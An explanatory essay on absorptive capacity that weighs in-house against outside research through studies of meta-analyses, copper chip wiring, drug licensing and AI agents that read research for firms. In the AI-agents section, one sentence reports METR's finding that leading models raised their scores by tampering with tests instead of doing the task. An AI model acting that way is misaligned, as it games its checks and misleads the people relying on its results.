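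Some of the practices cited as examples of absorption would hardly show up in an R&D budget. At the design company IDEO, a prototype had to perform at least as well as anything on the market before the project could continue. The rule was meant to stop bad projects, but it also forced engineers to learn what everyone else had done. Intel told its factories to copy a successful manufacturing process exactly and improve it only after it worked, because people often don't know which details made it succeed. The industrial company 3M let staff spend 15% of their time on projects of their own choice and offered up to $50,000 to develop a promising product.

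These examples make the idea more concrete, but they come mostly from admired companies. Many unsuccessful firms may also have given their engineers free time. Showing that a routine matters would require comparing firms that have it with similar firms that don't. Lewin and colleagues say such routines can be observed and measured, but they propose a way to classify them and leave the measuring to others. The published version, *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* (2011), counts more than 10,000 papers, chapters and books that cite the concept, yet describes the routines behind it as still a black box, with very few exceptions.

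Volberda and colleagues think the neglect extends to individuals. They mapped 1,213 publications from 1992 to 2005 by their keywords and found that most of the research was about R&D and technology, while hardly any keywords referred to individuals or managers. They are not entirely consistent, since they also say that research on managers had grown strongly. But they say little is known about how staff turnover affects absorptive capacity, and that is a real gap. If the only chemist who understands solid electrolytes leaves the battery maker, its ability to use the consortium's results may collapse even though its research budget stays the same.

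Managers affect absorption because they decide where staff look for knowledge. Volberda and colleagues describe managers who think of a company as a tool for reaching preset goals, and who therefore don't see the outside world as a source of useful knowledge. Such a manager could run a large laboratory that ignores work done elsewhere. A 2004 study by Lenox and King found that managers could raise a firm's ability to adopt a new practice by giving staff information about it. The information helped less where staff had already seen others adopt the practice, presumably because they knew more to begin with.

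### What hundreds of studies found

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, now make it possible to compare research budgets with other measures of absorptive capacity. *The capacity to innovate* (Zou, Ertug and George, 2018) combined 241 studies. Some measured absorptive capacity from records, most often as R&D intensity. Others asked managers in surveys how well their firm finds, understands and uses outside knowledge. The table shows average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

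| Measure of absorptive capacity | Outcome | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records, all studies | Innovation | 0.14 |
| Records, firms followed over time | Innovation | 0.04 |
| Records, firms compared at one time | Innovation | 0.20 |
| Survey | Innovation | 0.48 |
| Records | Financial results in accounts | −0.01 |
| Survey | Financial results in accounts | 0.17 |
| Survey | Financial results as managers rate them | 0.36 |

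Absorptive capacity measured from records has a correlation of 0.14 with innovation, so it accounts for about 2% of the variation in innovation between firms. Measured by survey, it accounts for about 23%. This seems to strongly support the view that R&D spending leaves out most of the absorptive capacity that matters for innovation.

But part of the gap probably comes from the surveys. The same manager often answers the questions about absorptive capacity and about innovation, and a manager who is proud of the firm will give high marks for both. The last two rows suggest how large this effect might be. When researchers took financial results from accounts instead of asking managers, the correlation was half as large. All the survey studies looked at firms at a single time, so the fairest comparison for innovation is between 0.48 and 0.20. If inflated answers account for half of the 0.48,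 the remaining 0.24 is close to the 0.20.

In the few studies that used both measures, a firm's survey score and its R&D intensity were only weakly correlated, at 0.185 on average. Zou and colleagues suggest that R&D intensity misses some of the four steps. R&D intensity is also a poor measure of how much research a firm does. A company with sales of $10 billion and a $200 million laboratory has an R&D intensity of 2%, while one with sales of $50 million and a $5 million laboratory has an intensity of 10%. The first company has the lower intensity but can afford about forty times as many chemists to read reports.

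*In search of precision in absorptive capacity research* (Song, Gnyawali and colleagues, 2018) divides the measures differently, into what a firm spends on building knowledge, what it already knows, and how it spreads knowledge internally. Spending was the most commonly used measure and had the weakest average relationship with firms' results. The organisational view predicts this, but the finding doesn't show that spending is unimportant. If a firm needed five years of spending to build up its knowledge, this year's knowledge would predict this year's results better than this year's spending, even if spending had produced all of that knowledge.

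Internal communication seems to help too. Zou and colleagues found a closer link between absorptive capacity and innovation in samples of firms that reported more trust and a stronger shared identity. When the score for trust and shared identity was 80% of the maximum rather than 70%, the correlation was about 0.09 higher. This supports Zahra and George's claim that such ties help firms use what they understand. The finding rests on only 22 studies, though, and compares the average firm in one study with the average firm in another. A 2024 review by Pertiwi, Mursitama and colleagues, *The Under-Developed Social Integration Mechanism as Moderating Factor of Two-Dimensional Absorptive Capacity*, still found that researchers had neglected the subject.

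Some results don't fit Cohen and Levinthal's account well. If absorptive capacity builds up over time, older firms should have more of it, but Zou and colleagues found a correlation of −0.04 between the two. Stettler, Moosauer and colleagues (2024), in *Absorptive capacity in a more (or less) absorptive environment*, combined 145 studies of about 435,000 firms. The effect of absorptive capacity on innovation was twice as large in low-tech manufacturing and services as in high-tech industries, whereas Cohen and Levinthal expected firms to need it most where technology moves fast.

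A possible reply is that if almost every firm in a high-tech industry has a good laboratory, the remaining differences between laboratories may explain little about which firms succeed, even though every firm needs one. Stettler and colleagues also found a stronger link with bringing products to market than with invention. This fits the situation of a consortium member, which can leave much of the early invention to the common laboratory but has to make its own batteries.

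### What the budget still tells us

A well-organised firm still needs its own chemists. In the example of the 40 findings, the number a firm uses is the number it understands multiplied by its efficiency factor, so a firm that understands nothing uses nothing. A firm that improves its organisation may even find it worthwhile to hire chemists who would have been a waste of money before. If another chemist would let a firm understand two more findings, the badly organised member would use 0.2 more and the well-organised one 1.2 more.

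The critique does weaken two common inferences from research budgets. A consortium member that spends $15 million in-house is not necessarily absorbing anything, since the money could pay for its own inventions or for reports that nobody reads. And a member that spends little may absorb a lot by other means, such as having factory engineers run many trials. Criadoperez et al. (2020) combined studies of the factors associated with higher absorptive capacity and found that information systems, collaboration and employees' motivation to learn all matter, along with prior knowledge. But motivation and good software probably wouldn't help a firm much with new electrolyte chemistry if it had no chemists.

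A better measure would follow findings through a firm. For each of the 40 findings, a researcher could record whether anyone at the firm thought it important, whether the chemists could explain it correctly, whether the firm tested it, and whether the firm used it in a battery. If the firm rejected a finding, the researcher should also record why, and check a few years later whether the decision was right. This would distinguish a firm that can't understand solid electrolytes from one whose managers won't fund work on them.

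A researcher could test chemists' understanding by asking them to predict the outcome of the common laboratory's next experiment before anyone sees the result. Chemists asked directly whether they understand a result would tend to flatter themselves. If chemists at firms with their own electrolyte research predicted much better than equally qualified chemists at firms without it, that would be good evidence that doing research helps people understand other people's research. To find out whether understanding increases sales, the researcher should take later sales figures from accounts and not from the same chemists or their managers. The researcher would also have to continue the study for several years and keep track of who left.

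A consortium is a good place to do this because it knows what it sent to each member and when. The members might well refuse, though, since a list of the findings a firm is testing would reveal to its rivals what it plans to sell.

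## The case that outside research can replace in-house research

A battery maker can buy a coating machine without knowing how to build one. If it could buy a better electrolyte in the same way, it would need someone to test a sample and negotiate a price, but might not need a research laboratory.

### Knowledge that firms can buy

Arora and Gambardella (1994), in *The changing technology of technological change*, argue that a change in the form of knowledge makes it more feasible to replace in-house research with outside research. Most innovations used to come from trial and error, and the result of one trial was of little use elsewhere. Progress in science, instruments and computing has made it easier to find the general principle behind a result. A firm that knows only that a certain additive works in its own batteries has little to sell, but one that understands how a class of additives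 protects an electrode can write that down and sell it to any battery maker.

Some firms can specialise in producing knowledge and others in using it, which Arora and Gambardella call the division of innovative labour. Their main example is the drug industry, described in *The Division of Innovative Labor in Biotechnology* (1995). Universities made the basic discoveries. Small companies, often founded by professors, turned these into possible drugs but usually couldn't afford clinical trials, so they offered their discoveries to large drug companies, which could pay for the trials and already had sales networks.

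The management literature on open innovation, a term Henry Chesbrough popularised in 2003, makes a similar case for firms in general. Denicolai, Ramirez and Tidd, in *Overcoming the false dichotomy between internal R&D and external knowledge acquisition*, add that outside knowledge may even be easier to use than a firm's own, because the seller has probably written it down and developed it far enough to show that it could make money.

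### Enough expertise to judge

Arora and Gambardella distinguish the ability to use outside technology from the ability to evaluate it, and they don't conclude that buyers can do without research. A firm with good factories and salespeople can make money from a new electrolyte, but it also has to pick the right one.

Suppose ten start-ups each offer the battery maker an electrolyte for $2 million. Two will work, and each of those is worth $15 million. A firm that can't tell them apart should buy all ten, which costs $20 million and brings in $30 million. A firm whose chemists can spot the two good ones pays $4 million for the same $30 million, so their judgement is worth $16 million. If only one electrolyte in ten worked, the firm without chemists should buy nothing, while the firm with them would still make $13 million.

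Arora and Gambardella studied how well the 26 largest American drug companies could use and evaluate outside technology. They took R&D spending and biotechnology patents as signs that a company could use it, and scientific papers relative to sales as a sign that it could evaluate it. Companies with more R&D and patents had more agreements with outside firms, while companies with more papers relative to sales had fewer. They infer that companies better able to evaluate technology choose more selectively. But a company with excellent scientists may also sign fewer agreements because it already has plenty of its own drugs, which they acknowledge could be true of Merck.

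This claim is weaker than saying that outside research replaces in-house research, but it still weakens the case for much of the battery maker's $15 million laboratory. A firm that only chooses between finished electrolytes may need only six good chemists and a test bench.

### How copper spread through the chip industry

Lim's *Basic Research, Applied Research, and Innovation in the Semiconductor and Pharmaceutical Industries* (2000) gives the most detailed evidence that firms can manage with little research of their own. It traces the switch from aluminium to copper wiring in chips. Copper contaminates silicon and is very hard to etch into shape. IBM got around these problems by reversing the usual steps. It cut grooves into an insulating layer, lined them with a protective barrier, filled them with copper by electroplating and polished the surface flat.

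IBM had worked on copper wiring for chips since the 1960s and announced in September 1997 that the technology was ready. Lim compared how much other firms had published on copper wiring with how soon they sold copper chips.

| Firm | Articles, 1985–1997 | Research began | First copper chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 40 | 1960s | 1998 |
| Motorola | 3 | 1990 | 1999 |
| TSMC | 0 | 1998 | 1999 |
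| UMC | 0 | 1998 | 1999 |
| AMD | 1 | 1995 | 2000 |
| Hitachi | 5 | about 1986 | 2000 (expected) |
| AT&T, later Lucent | 7 | 1993 | 2001 (expected) |

TSMC and UMC, Taiwanese companies that make chips for other firms, took about 18 months to produce their first copper chips. Those chips had only two copper layers, compared with IBM's six, but TSMC and UMC still beat firms that had started years earlier.

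Other companies used IBM's copper process instead of reinventing it, and every commercial version followed IBM's sequence of steps. Excluding firms' citations of their own work, copper patents cited IBM's patents 162 times and those of Texas Instruments, the next most cited company, 65 times.

Before 1997 much of the knowledge spread through SEMATECH, the American chip makers' consortium. From about 1988 it paid for research at several universities, which mostly rediscovered what IBM already knew but, unlike IBM, published it. Member firms met the graduate students at annual reviews and hired them. SEMATECH also paid IBM $1 million for samples and performance data, which helped the consortium choose electroplating over the alternatives. Motorola made particularly good use of this, supplying two consecutive directors of the consortium's wiring programme and recruiting people from IBM and the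 universities.

After 1997, equipment suppliers were the main source of copper wiring technology. UMC was an early customer of Novellus, which had secretly developed a copper machine with IBM, and TSMC worked with Applied Materials. Both chip makers had highly trained teams, but nobody on them had much experience with copper wiring. Their main job was to fit the suppliers' machines into a production process with hundreds of steps, where a small change in one step can ruin the next.

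So these firms still needed absorptive capacity, but of a different kind from IBM's. Lim (2009), in *The many faces of absorptive capacity*, distinguishes three kinds:

- **Disciplinary:** the firm takes part in a science and can draw on its general findings. IBM's research laboratory hired outstanding graduates but never anyone who had already worked on copper wiring.
- **Domain-specific:** the firm can pick up know-how about one technology, usually by collaborating and hiring. Motorola did this.
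- **Encoded:** the firm can integrate knowledge that suppliers have already built into machines, as TSMC and UMC did.

As a technology matures, more of the knowledge behind it is written down or built into equipment. A battery maker that waited long enough might therefore need only good process engineers. Cohen and Levinthal likewise expected firms to need less expertise to use finished equipment than to use raw research findings.

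The case is less favourable to outside research than it looks in the table. TSMC and UMC started after IBM and others had removed most of the uncertainty, so comparing their 18 months with IBM's three decades mostly compares copying with inventing. IBM also gained a lead of one to two years over most competitors and got more working chips from each batch. Some firms that had done research may have waited because they had less to gain. Intel said it could get the same performance from aluminium for a few more years. Lim says it is therefore hard to judge how well in-house R&D works compared with the alternatives.

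Lim also compared the chip and drug industries. Between 1985 and 1997, IBM and AT&T did a very large share of the chip industry's basic research, while many other firms produced patents. In the drug industry, the firms that did the basic research also tended to be the ones with patents. In both industries, applied research was spread about as widely as patents. Chip makers therefore seem to have found a substitute for doing their own basic research, but not for doing their own applied research.

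### Papers, graduates and patents

The chip makers used universities' papers, students and inventions together, so it is hard to separate their effects. In their study of public science, Arora and colleagues estimate the effect of each on 3,372 listed American companies between 1980 and 2015.

Promising fields attract both universities and companies, so the research of one can appear to cause the research of the other. To avoid this problem, one study used changes in federal agencies' research budgets that could be predicted from the party makeup of the relevant congressional subcommittees. If an agency that funds electrolyte chemistry gets more money for political reasons, battery makers see more university research even though their field hasn't become more promising.

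The table gives the estimated effect of an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely a quantity varies.

| More relevant university output | Company's patents | Company's papers | Prominent scientists employed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Doctoral graduates | +53% | +22% | +9% |
| Patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |

Companies hardly responded to the knowledge that was free to everyone. This is hard to reconcile with the older view of knowledge as a nearly free good, and it suggests that a consortium that mainly produces reports may have little effect on its members. A later version of the study, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, limits the finding to companies' direct response to papers at the time, so a paper could still matter ten years later. Papers and companies' own innovation reinforced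 each other more in the life sciences and among firms near the technological frontier.

An increase in graduates led companies to do more of their own research. This makes sense if laboratories need trained people and a larger supply of them makes a laboratory cheaper to run. It also means that firms don't usually hire new PhDs so that they can close their laboratories.

When universities patent more, companies do less research and their profits fall. The drop in research looks like the substitution that Arora and Gambardella predicted, but profits should have risen if companies were simply buying cheap inventions instead of making their own. Arora and colleagues conclude that university inventions compete with established companies, probably through start-ups, more than they supply them. A company may do less research because someone else's invention has made its own inventions less profitable,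 even if it can't use that invention.

Consortium members have a right to use the common laboratory's inventions, so they are better off than a company facing a start-up. But their rivals have the same right. If the laboratory finds an excellent electrolyte, all four battery makers will have it, and none can charge extra for it. A member might then cut its own electrolyte research because that work can no longer give it an advantage.

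Arora and colleagues found that the early corporate laboratories were especially active in the sciences where American universities were weak. Substitution between outside and in-house research may also explain this pattern.

### Hiring people who already know

Cohen and Levinthal doubted that hiring could substitute for building absorptive capacity, because a newcomer doesn't know the firm. The copper case suggests that hiring can work quite well when the firm already has competent engineers who know it. Each company that hired one former IBM engineer got years of experience for the price of a salary. The engineer co-wrote Intel's first article on copper wiring, shared patents with Cornell University and SEMATECH, worked at AMD, and then founded an equipment company.

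IBM's troubles in the early 1990s also helped its competitors. IBM nearly closed its copper project, and several important people left for competitors and suppliers. Secrecy agreements, which remain in force after employees leave, can slow the transfer of knowledge, and chip makers usually gave such recruits unrelated work for at least six to nine months.

But if all four battery makers closed their laboratories and planned to hire electrolyte experts when they needed them, they would rely on universities, firms outside the consortium and the common laboratory to train those experts. This could work in a large field but would work badly in a small one, where the only people with ten years' experience may all work for the common laboratory. Hiring them away would damage the research that the members are paying for.

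### Buying the finished technology

A firm that licenses a technology doesn't have to discover it, but still has to make it work in its own products. Ceccagnoli and Jiang (2013), in *The Cost of Integrating External Technologies*, give the example of Apple, which invested heavily in changing the processor technology that it licensed from ARM for the iPad 2. They expect this integration cost to be lower for buyers with more absorptive capacity, and higher where research and manufacturing depend closely on each other. Batteries are probably a high-cost case, because a new electrolyte may corrode existing parts or need a different way of filling the cell.

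The seller of a technology can do part of the work of integrating it. Suppose a start-up and a battery maker would gain a combined $19 million by agreeing a licence instead of competing, before counting the cost of integration. If the battery maker has few chemists, integration costs $25 million, so there is no deal. If the start-up can cut that cost by 40% by explaining its technology well, integration costs $15 million and the licence is worthwhile. A battery maker with many chemists might face a cost of only $10 million, and would buy the licence with or without help.

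Ceccagnoli and Jiang studied 519 small American technology firms between 1996 and 2007. Firms that were better at transferring knowledge were more likely to license their technology, and this ability mattered more in industries where buyers typically had weak absorptive capacity. Ceccagnoli and Jiang counted deals, so their results don't show whether buyers with weak absorptive capacity were happy with what they bought. Still, the results suggest that a consortium could reduce its members' in-house spending somewhat by sending people from the common laboratory to the members' factories.

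Buying research is also supposed to be faster than doing it. Denicolai and colleagues followed 325 listed European companies from 2008 to 2012 and found that outside knowledge brought returns sooner, while internal knowledge brought higher returns over the longer term. They measured returns as growth in the book value of internally generated knowledge, such as patents and software, so money spent on internal research contributes to the figure almost by definition. Accounting rules also count only later development, not early research, which would make internal R&D look slow. The study is therefore weak evidence about how soon a battery maker would profit from a licence.

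More basically, there may be nothing suitable to buy. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, used patents' citations of papers to measure how often inventors build on new science. They found a decline for the most novel science, which coincided with large firms' withdrawal from research. Start-ups with venture capital seem to have filled the gap in the life sciences and information technology, but not in chemicals and materials. The link between the decline and large firms' withdrawal is a correlation, and novel science may have become harder to use for other reasons. But batteries are mostly chemicals and materials, so a battery maker should be cautious about copying a strategy that works for drug companies.

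### AI agents that do the reading

AI agents, which can read papers and write and run code with little supervision, are a newer substitute for in-house researchers. If an agent could explain every report from the common laboratory and work out what it implied for the firm's own cells, the firm might need far fewer chemists to absorb the same research.

Some tests measure parts of this ability. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gave AI agents the code and data behind 90 published papers and asked them to reproduce the results. The best agent got 21% of the hardest tasks right. In December 2025, Kapoor reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95%, after some corrections to the grading, and declared the test solved.

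*PaperBench* (2025), by Starace, Jaffe, Sherburn and colleagues, is harder because agents have to write the code themselves from the paper. In April 2025 the best agent scored 21% on 20 machine learning papers. On three of those papers, people with or studying for a doctorate in the field scored 41% after 48 hours. Agents have improved enormously since then, so the 21% score is a poor guide to what they can do now.

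Agents can also apply what they read. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse described Robin, a system of agents that searched the literature on a common cause of blindness and proposed treating it with a drug that doctors already used for glaucoma. Robin also suggested the experiments and analysed the data, but people had to do the laboratory work.

Video games provide a striking example of how AI can make outside knowledge easier to absorb. A finished game is a long list of machine instructions, and recovering readable source code from it used to take teams of volunteers years. By October 2026, 404 Media reported, hobbyists were using AI to do it, and mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products had appeared. TechSpot explained that the work suits agents because they can automatically check the result against the original. An agent rewrites a piece of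 the game, converts it back into machine instructions and compares the two. If they differ, it tries again, so the method can work without anyone understanding the code.

Expertise is worth most where checking a suggestion is slow and expensive, as it is with batteries. Suppose an agent's suggestions are right 5% of the time, so it needs 20 attempts on average, and an expert could raise this to 50%, or two attempts. If an attempt costs $2, as it might in software, the expert saves $36. If each attempt means building cells and charging them for months at a cost of $20,000, the expert saves $360,000.

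Someone also has to decide what to check. For a copied game, the original is a complete standard, because a perfect copy can't be missing anything. But a battery test that measures only how much charge a battery holds would pass one that catches fire, and a firm with no chemists might not notice the gap. AI agents sometimes exploit such gaps deliberately. In June 2025 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that leading models had raised their scores by tampering with tests instead of doing the task.

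These are good reasons to keep some experts, but they are becoming weaker reasons to keep a whole laboratory. Another agent could increasingly fill the role of the expert who raises the success rate from 5% to 50%. Better simulations and automated laboratories make each check cheaper. The common laboratory could also send a standard set of tests with every result, so that each member doesn't have to design its own. A member's own people are most knowledgeable about which results matter to its factory, but much of that knowledge belongs to engineers who would stay even if the member closed its own laboratory.

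Agents that can read outside research cheaply also weaken the argument from lockout, because a firm that can catch up later has less reason to pay for a laboratory now. In the earlier example, a battery maker stayed out of solid electrolytes because returning would cost $45 million for a gain of $40 million. If agents cut the cost to $25 million, the firm should return. Agents might also help convince it that the technology's prospects had improved.

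Rivals can use the same agents, so firms could again wait for each other's research, as in the example of Leahy and Neary's model. There, firms that shared results but set separate budgets did little research if absorbing the results took no effort. Agents could therefore lead firms to shrink their in-house laboratories, even when those firms would have gained from doing more research together.

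## Whether in-house and outside research raise each other's returns

Suppose two battery makers are alike except that one has a $15 million research laboratory and the other a $2 million one. Both receive the same new report from the common laboratory. If a firm needs to do its own research to use outside research, the report should be worth more to the firm with the larger laboratory. If outside research can replace in-house research, the report should be worth more to the firm with the smaller laboratory, which has fewer findings of its own.

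Economists call in-house and outside research complements if each raises the return on the other, and substitutes if each lowers it. Cohen and Levinthal's 1989 regressions couldn't show which case is more common, because they explained how much research firms did, not what they gained from it. Later researchers have looked at the gains, usually with one of two tests.

### How the tests work

One test is a regression with an interaction term, which is a firm's own research multiplied by the outside research it can draw on. Suppose a researcher collects figures from many battery makers, in millions of dollars, and estimates that

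sales of new products = 10 + x + 0.5K + 0.05xK

where x is a firm's own R&D and K is the outside research. The interaction term is 0.05xK. Another $1 million of outside research then adds 0.5 + 0.05x to sales. That is $0.6 million for the firm with the $2 million laboratory and $1.25 million for the firm with the $15 million one, so the two kinds of research are complements. If the 0.05 were −0.02, the same outside research would add $0.46 million and $0.20 million, and they would be substitutes.

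For the other test, a researcher only has to know whether a firm does each kind of research. The researcher sorts firms into four groups, finds the average result in each, and calculates

(both − in-house only) − (outside only − neither)

In-house and outside research are complements if outside research adds more at firms that do their own research than at firms that don't, and substitutes if it adds less. Suppose new products bring in 10% of sales at firms that do neither, 14% at firms with only in-house research, 13% at firms with only outside research and 20% at firms with both. Outside research then adds 6 percentage points at firms with in-house research and 3 points at firms without it, so the two are complements. If the figure for firms with both were 15%, outside research would add only 1 point at firms with in-house research, and the two would be substitutes. Firms with both would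 still get the largest share of their sales from new products, so that lead alone doesn't show whether the two are complements.

The answer can also depend on whether gains are measured in patents or percentages. Suppose outside research raises a small laboratory's output from 10 to 12 patents a year and a large one's from 40 to 46. The large laboratory gains more patents, but its percentage gain is smaller, 15% against 20%. A researcher will therefore find that in-house and outside research are complements when counting patents, but substitutes when using percentages. A firm deciding whether a laboratory pays for itself should care about the number of patents.

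### Better firms

Firms choose their own research strategies, and those that do both in-house and outside research may simply be better firms. Suppose good management adds 10 percentage points to the share of sales from new products, and 60% of the firms that do both are well managed, against 20% in each of the other three groups. The four-group test will then show 4 points of complementarity even if in-house and outside research have no effect on each other's returns.

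The bias can also go the other way. A 2006 study by Higgins and Rodriguez found that firms were more likely to buy technology when their own research was becoming less productive, according to Hagedoorn and Wang's *Is there complementarity or substitutability between internal and external R&D strategies?* (2010). If the buyers are troubled firms with large laboratories, outside research will look less useful to firms with laboratories than it is.

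Following the same firms over time partly solves this problem, because it removes any differences between them that never change. *Dynamic Complementarities in Innovation Strategies* (2014) did this with Irish plants. Comparing plants at a single time gave no evidence of complementarity, but plants that switched to an open strategy, with links to outside sources, produced more innovations. The problem remains if a plant switches just when it gets a new manager or a promising product.

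### Belgian manufacturers

The best-known use of the four-group test is Cassiman and Veugelers (2004), *In Search of Complementarity in the Innovation Strategy*. They used a 1993 survey of Belgian manufacturers, 269 of which were trying to innovate and answered all the necessary questions. A firm counted as buying outside technology if it licensed technology, paid for contract research or advice, took over a company for its technology, or hired away skilled staff. The table shows the share of 1992 sales that came from products introduced or substantially improved since 1990.

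| Strategy | Firms | Sales from new products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 16 | 14.9% |
| Own R&D only | 59 | 13.5% |
| Outside technology only | 16 | 9.7% |
| Both | 178 | 20.5% |

Among firms with their own R&D, those that bought technology did 7.0 points better than those that didn't, while among firms without R&D, buyers did 5.2 points worse. The difference between these two effects, 12.2 points, is the estimate of complementarity. Controlling for firms' size, industry, exports and spending on innovation raises it slightly to 12.8 points, which is statistically significant at the 5% level.

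That is a large effect, but two of the groups have only 16 firms each, and more than 5 of the 12 points depend on comparing those two groups. Based on the survey's figures, the plausible range for the simple estimate of 12.2 points is about −2 to 27. The firms that did neither kind of research are also unusual because they all said they were innovating. Ten of them had bought equipment or picked up knowledge informally, and some may have been benefiting from earlier research.

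Cassiman and Veugelers also tried to correct for better firms choosing better strategies. They predicted each firm's strategy from characteristics such as its size and industry, and used the prediction in place of its actual choice. The estimate fell to about 4 points with one prediction method and to −18 with another, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. They attribute this to the predictions, which were right for only about six firms in ten. That is a reasonable explanation, but it means better management could still account for the original result.

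Their second kind of evidence came from firms' choices. A firm that can protect its inventions through secrecy or a head start has more reason to do its own research but, they argue, no direct reason to buy technology. If in-house research makes bought technology more valuable, such firms should still buy more of it, and these firms did. The evidence would be more convincing if good protection had no direct effect on buying, but a battery maker that is good at keeping secrets can also hide how it has used a licensed electrolyte, which may give it more reason to license one.

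Firms were also more likely to do both if they relied much more on universities and research institutes for information than on suppliers and customers. Cassiman and Veugelers take this as a sign that basic research helps a firm combine inside and outside knowledge. In the published version, *In Search of Complementarity in Innovation Strategy* (2006), they argue that accounting for such circumstances also improves the test for complementarity. But they measure where a firm gets information, not whether it does basic research. A firm that pays a university for contract research also counts as buying technology, so firms close to universities would often be counted as doing both.

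### How much research a drug company needs

The Belgian data don't show whether a large laboratory makes better use of outside research than a small one. Hagedoorn and Wang studied this question in 83 established drug companies between 1986 and 2000, when biotechnology was changing how companies found new drugs. They counted each company's biotechnology patents and recorded whether it had formed a research alliance with a biotechnology firm or bought one for its research.

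Hagedoorn and Wang found that in-house and outside research were substitutes in companies whose R&D spending was below 886, presumably in millions of dollars a year, and complements in companies that spent between about 1,364 and 2,689. They found no significant effect between 886 and about 1,364. They suggest that companies below the 886 threshold may lack the absorptive capacity to choose outside projects well and combine them with their own. If so, a firm needs to do a certain amount of research before doing more helps it absorb outside work.

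The threshold comes partly from the equation, in which the interaction changes linearly with in-house R&D. Any sloping line crosses zero somewhere, so the data support the upward slope better than a specific budget at which substitution ends. The results were also significant only at the 10% level. Because the test uses percentage gains, a company below the threshold might still get more additional patents from an alliance if it had a larger laboratory.

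In 2010 Morgan Stanley proposed that drug companies stop doing research, license all their potential drugs from outside and do only the development, an approach called "search and development". The year before, GlaxoSmithKline had ended a famous neuroscience programme to free up money for its goal of spending half its R&D budget on outside projects.

In *Behind the Scenes*, Ceccagnoli, Higgins and Palermo (2014) tested whether in-house research and licensing are substitutes, as the advice to abandon in-house research assumes. They followed 94 drug companies from 1997 to 2005 and compared spending on each with the number of drugs in development, giving more weight to drugs that were likelier to win approval. On average, the two were neither complements nor substitutes. This weakens the case for abandoning research, because the companies' own research was not making licences less productive.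 It also fits poorly with Cohen and Levinthal's argument, which implies that in-house research should make licences more productive.

To account for some firms being better at research than others, Ceccagnoli and colleagues used changes in spending that they could predict from features of the market for new drugs, such as the number of competitors. A company that does more research because its market has become more profitable has not necessarily become better at research. One of their measures is doubtful, though, because they calculated a company's potential market by adding up the markets for all its drugs in development. A company with more drugs will tend to have a larger total, and the number of drugs is what they were trying to explain. They report that other combinations of measures gave similar average results.

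An average of zero could hide large differences between companies. In the main analysis, complementarity was stronger in companies that published more scientific papers, which fits the idea that doing its own research helps a firm judge what to buy. But two simpler methods gave the opposite result. The publication counts may also be unreliable, since they place AstraZeneca, one of the world's largest drug companies, among those with the fewest papers.

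The more consistent finding was that complementarity was stronger in companies working on many types of disease. Such a company has more places to use a discovery. For example, regulators approved Topamax for epilepsy, and doctors later used it for obesity. Nelson made much the same argument in 1959 about diversified firms and basic research. A company that makes only one type of battery would gain less this way.

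### Research compared with development

Statistics usually combine research and development, but a firm might need one much more than the other to use outside knowledge. *Research versus development, external knowledge, and firm innovation* (Lopes-Bento and Simeth, 2024) separates the two in annual survey data on 4,469 Spanish firms from 2010 to 2015. It also counts how many of seven types of outside source, including universities, suppliers and competitors, each firm considered at least moderately important.

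The table gives the gain from using one more type of source, for a firm that already uses the average number, about three.

| Research as a share of R&D | Increase in share of sales from new products |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.1 points |
| 25% | 2.5 points |
| 80% | 1.1 points |

Firms that concentrated on research gained about a third as much from each additional source as firms that did only development. Research was still useful in itself, but in the main estimates its advantage over development disappeared once a firm used about five types of source.

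This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if doing research is the best way to learn from other people's research. Lopes-Bento and Simeth suggest as explanations that a firm close to the scientific frontier may already know much of what outsiders could tell it, and that its researchers may give away findings that are hard to protect when they talk to outsiders.

They tested the second explanation by dividing industries according to how much firms relied on patents. In-house research reduced the gains from outside sources in industries that made little use of patents, but had no significant effect in the others. The difference between the two groups was clear, which suggests that leaks matter. But when they divided individual firms by their reliance on patents, the results hardly differed between the groups.

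The main result also held when the researchers compared each firm with itself over time, although the effect was about a third smaller. They don't claim to have shown cause and effect. The firms themselves rated how important each source was, and a firm whose latest product came from a supplier's suggestion would naturally call suppliers important. The survey also counted only products introduced in the last three years, while research may take ten years to produce one. A battery maker that learned a lot from universities about solid electrolytes could have no new product yet.

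The study's biggest limitation for consortium members is that every firm in the sample did some R&D, so it can't show what would happen to a firm that closed its laboratory. It suggests that members may need developers more than researchers. When Lopes-Bento and Simeth looked at amounts of money instead of shares, more spending on research was associated with smaller gains from outside sources, but more spending on development was not. Lim's study of copper wiring also supports this, since process engineers with no research experience in copper were able to adopt it.

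### Catching up with the leading country

In *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D* (2004), Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen compared whole industries across twelve OECD countries. They measured how much an industry had to learn by how far its productivity was behind the most productive country's.

The leading country's industry has no one to copy, so its R&D has to raise productivity mainly through invention. An industry further behind can also use R&D to understand what the leader does. Suppose spending another 1% of output on R&D adds 0.4 points to annual productivity growth in the leading country and 0.7 points in a country half as productive. The extra 0.3 points would be the gain from absorption.

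R&D raised productivity growth more in industries that were further behind, in addition to its ordinary effect through invention. This is good evidence, drawn from many industries, that research helps with learning. However, it depends on comparing industries that differ in other ways, and an industry that is increasing its R&D may also be buying better machines and hiring better managers.

Industry totals also can't show which firms have to do the research. If one battery maker studies the leader's technology and its engineers then move to three competitors, the whole industry can catch up even though three of the four firms do no research. A shared laboratory might also absorb the technology for all four. So the result supports only the weaker claim that someone has to do research to absorb foreign technology, not that every firm has to.

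### Changes that firms didn't choose

Changes in tax law give a cleaner comparison than firms' own decisions, because firms can't choose the law. Hagedoorn and Wang report that Todd Watkins and Lolita Paff used such changes in a 2009 study and found that firms substituted between in-house research and outside basic research when the relative tax cost of the two changed.

But "substitute" means something different here. Watkins and Paff studied how firms change their spending when prices change, while the tests above check whether one kind of research makes the other more productive. A battery maker with a fixed research budget will tend to move money towards whichever kind becomes cheaper, even if each makes the other more valuable. The tax result is therefore better evidence about how firms divide a budget than about absorption.

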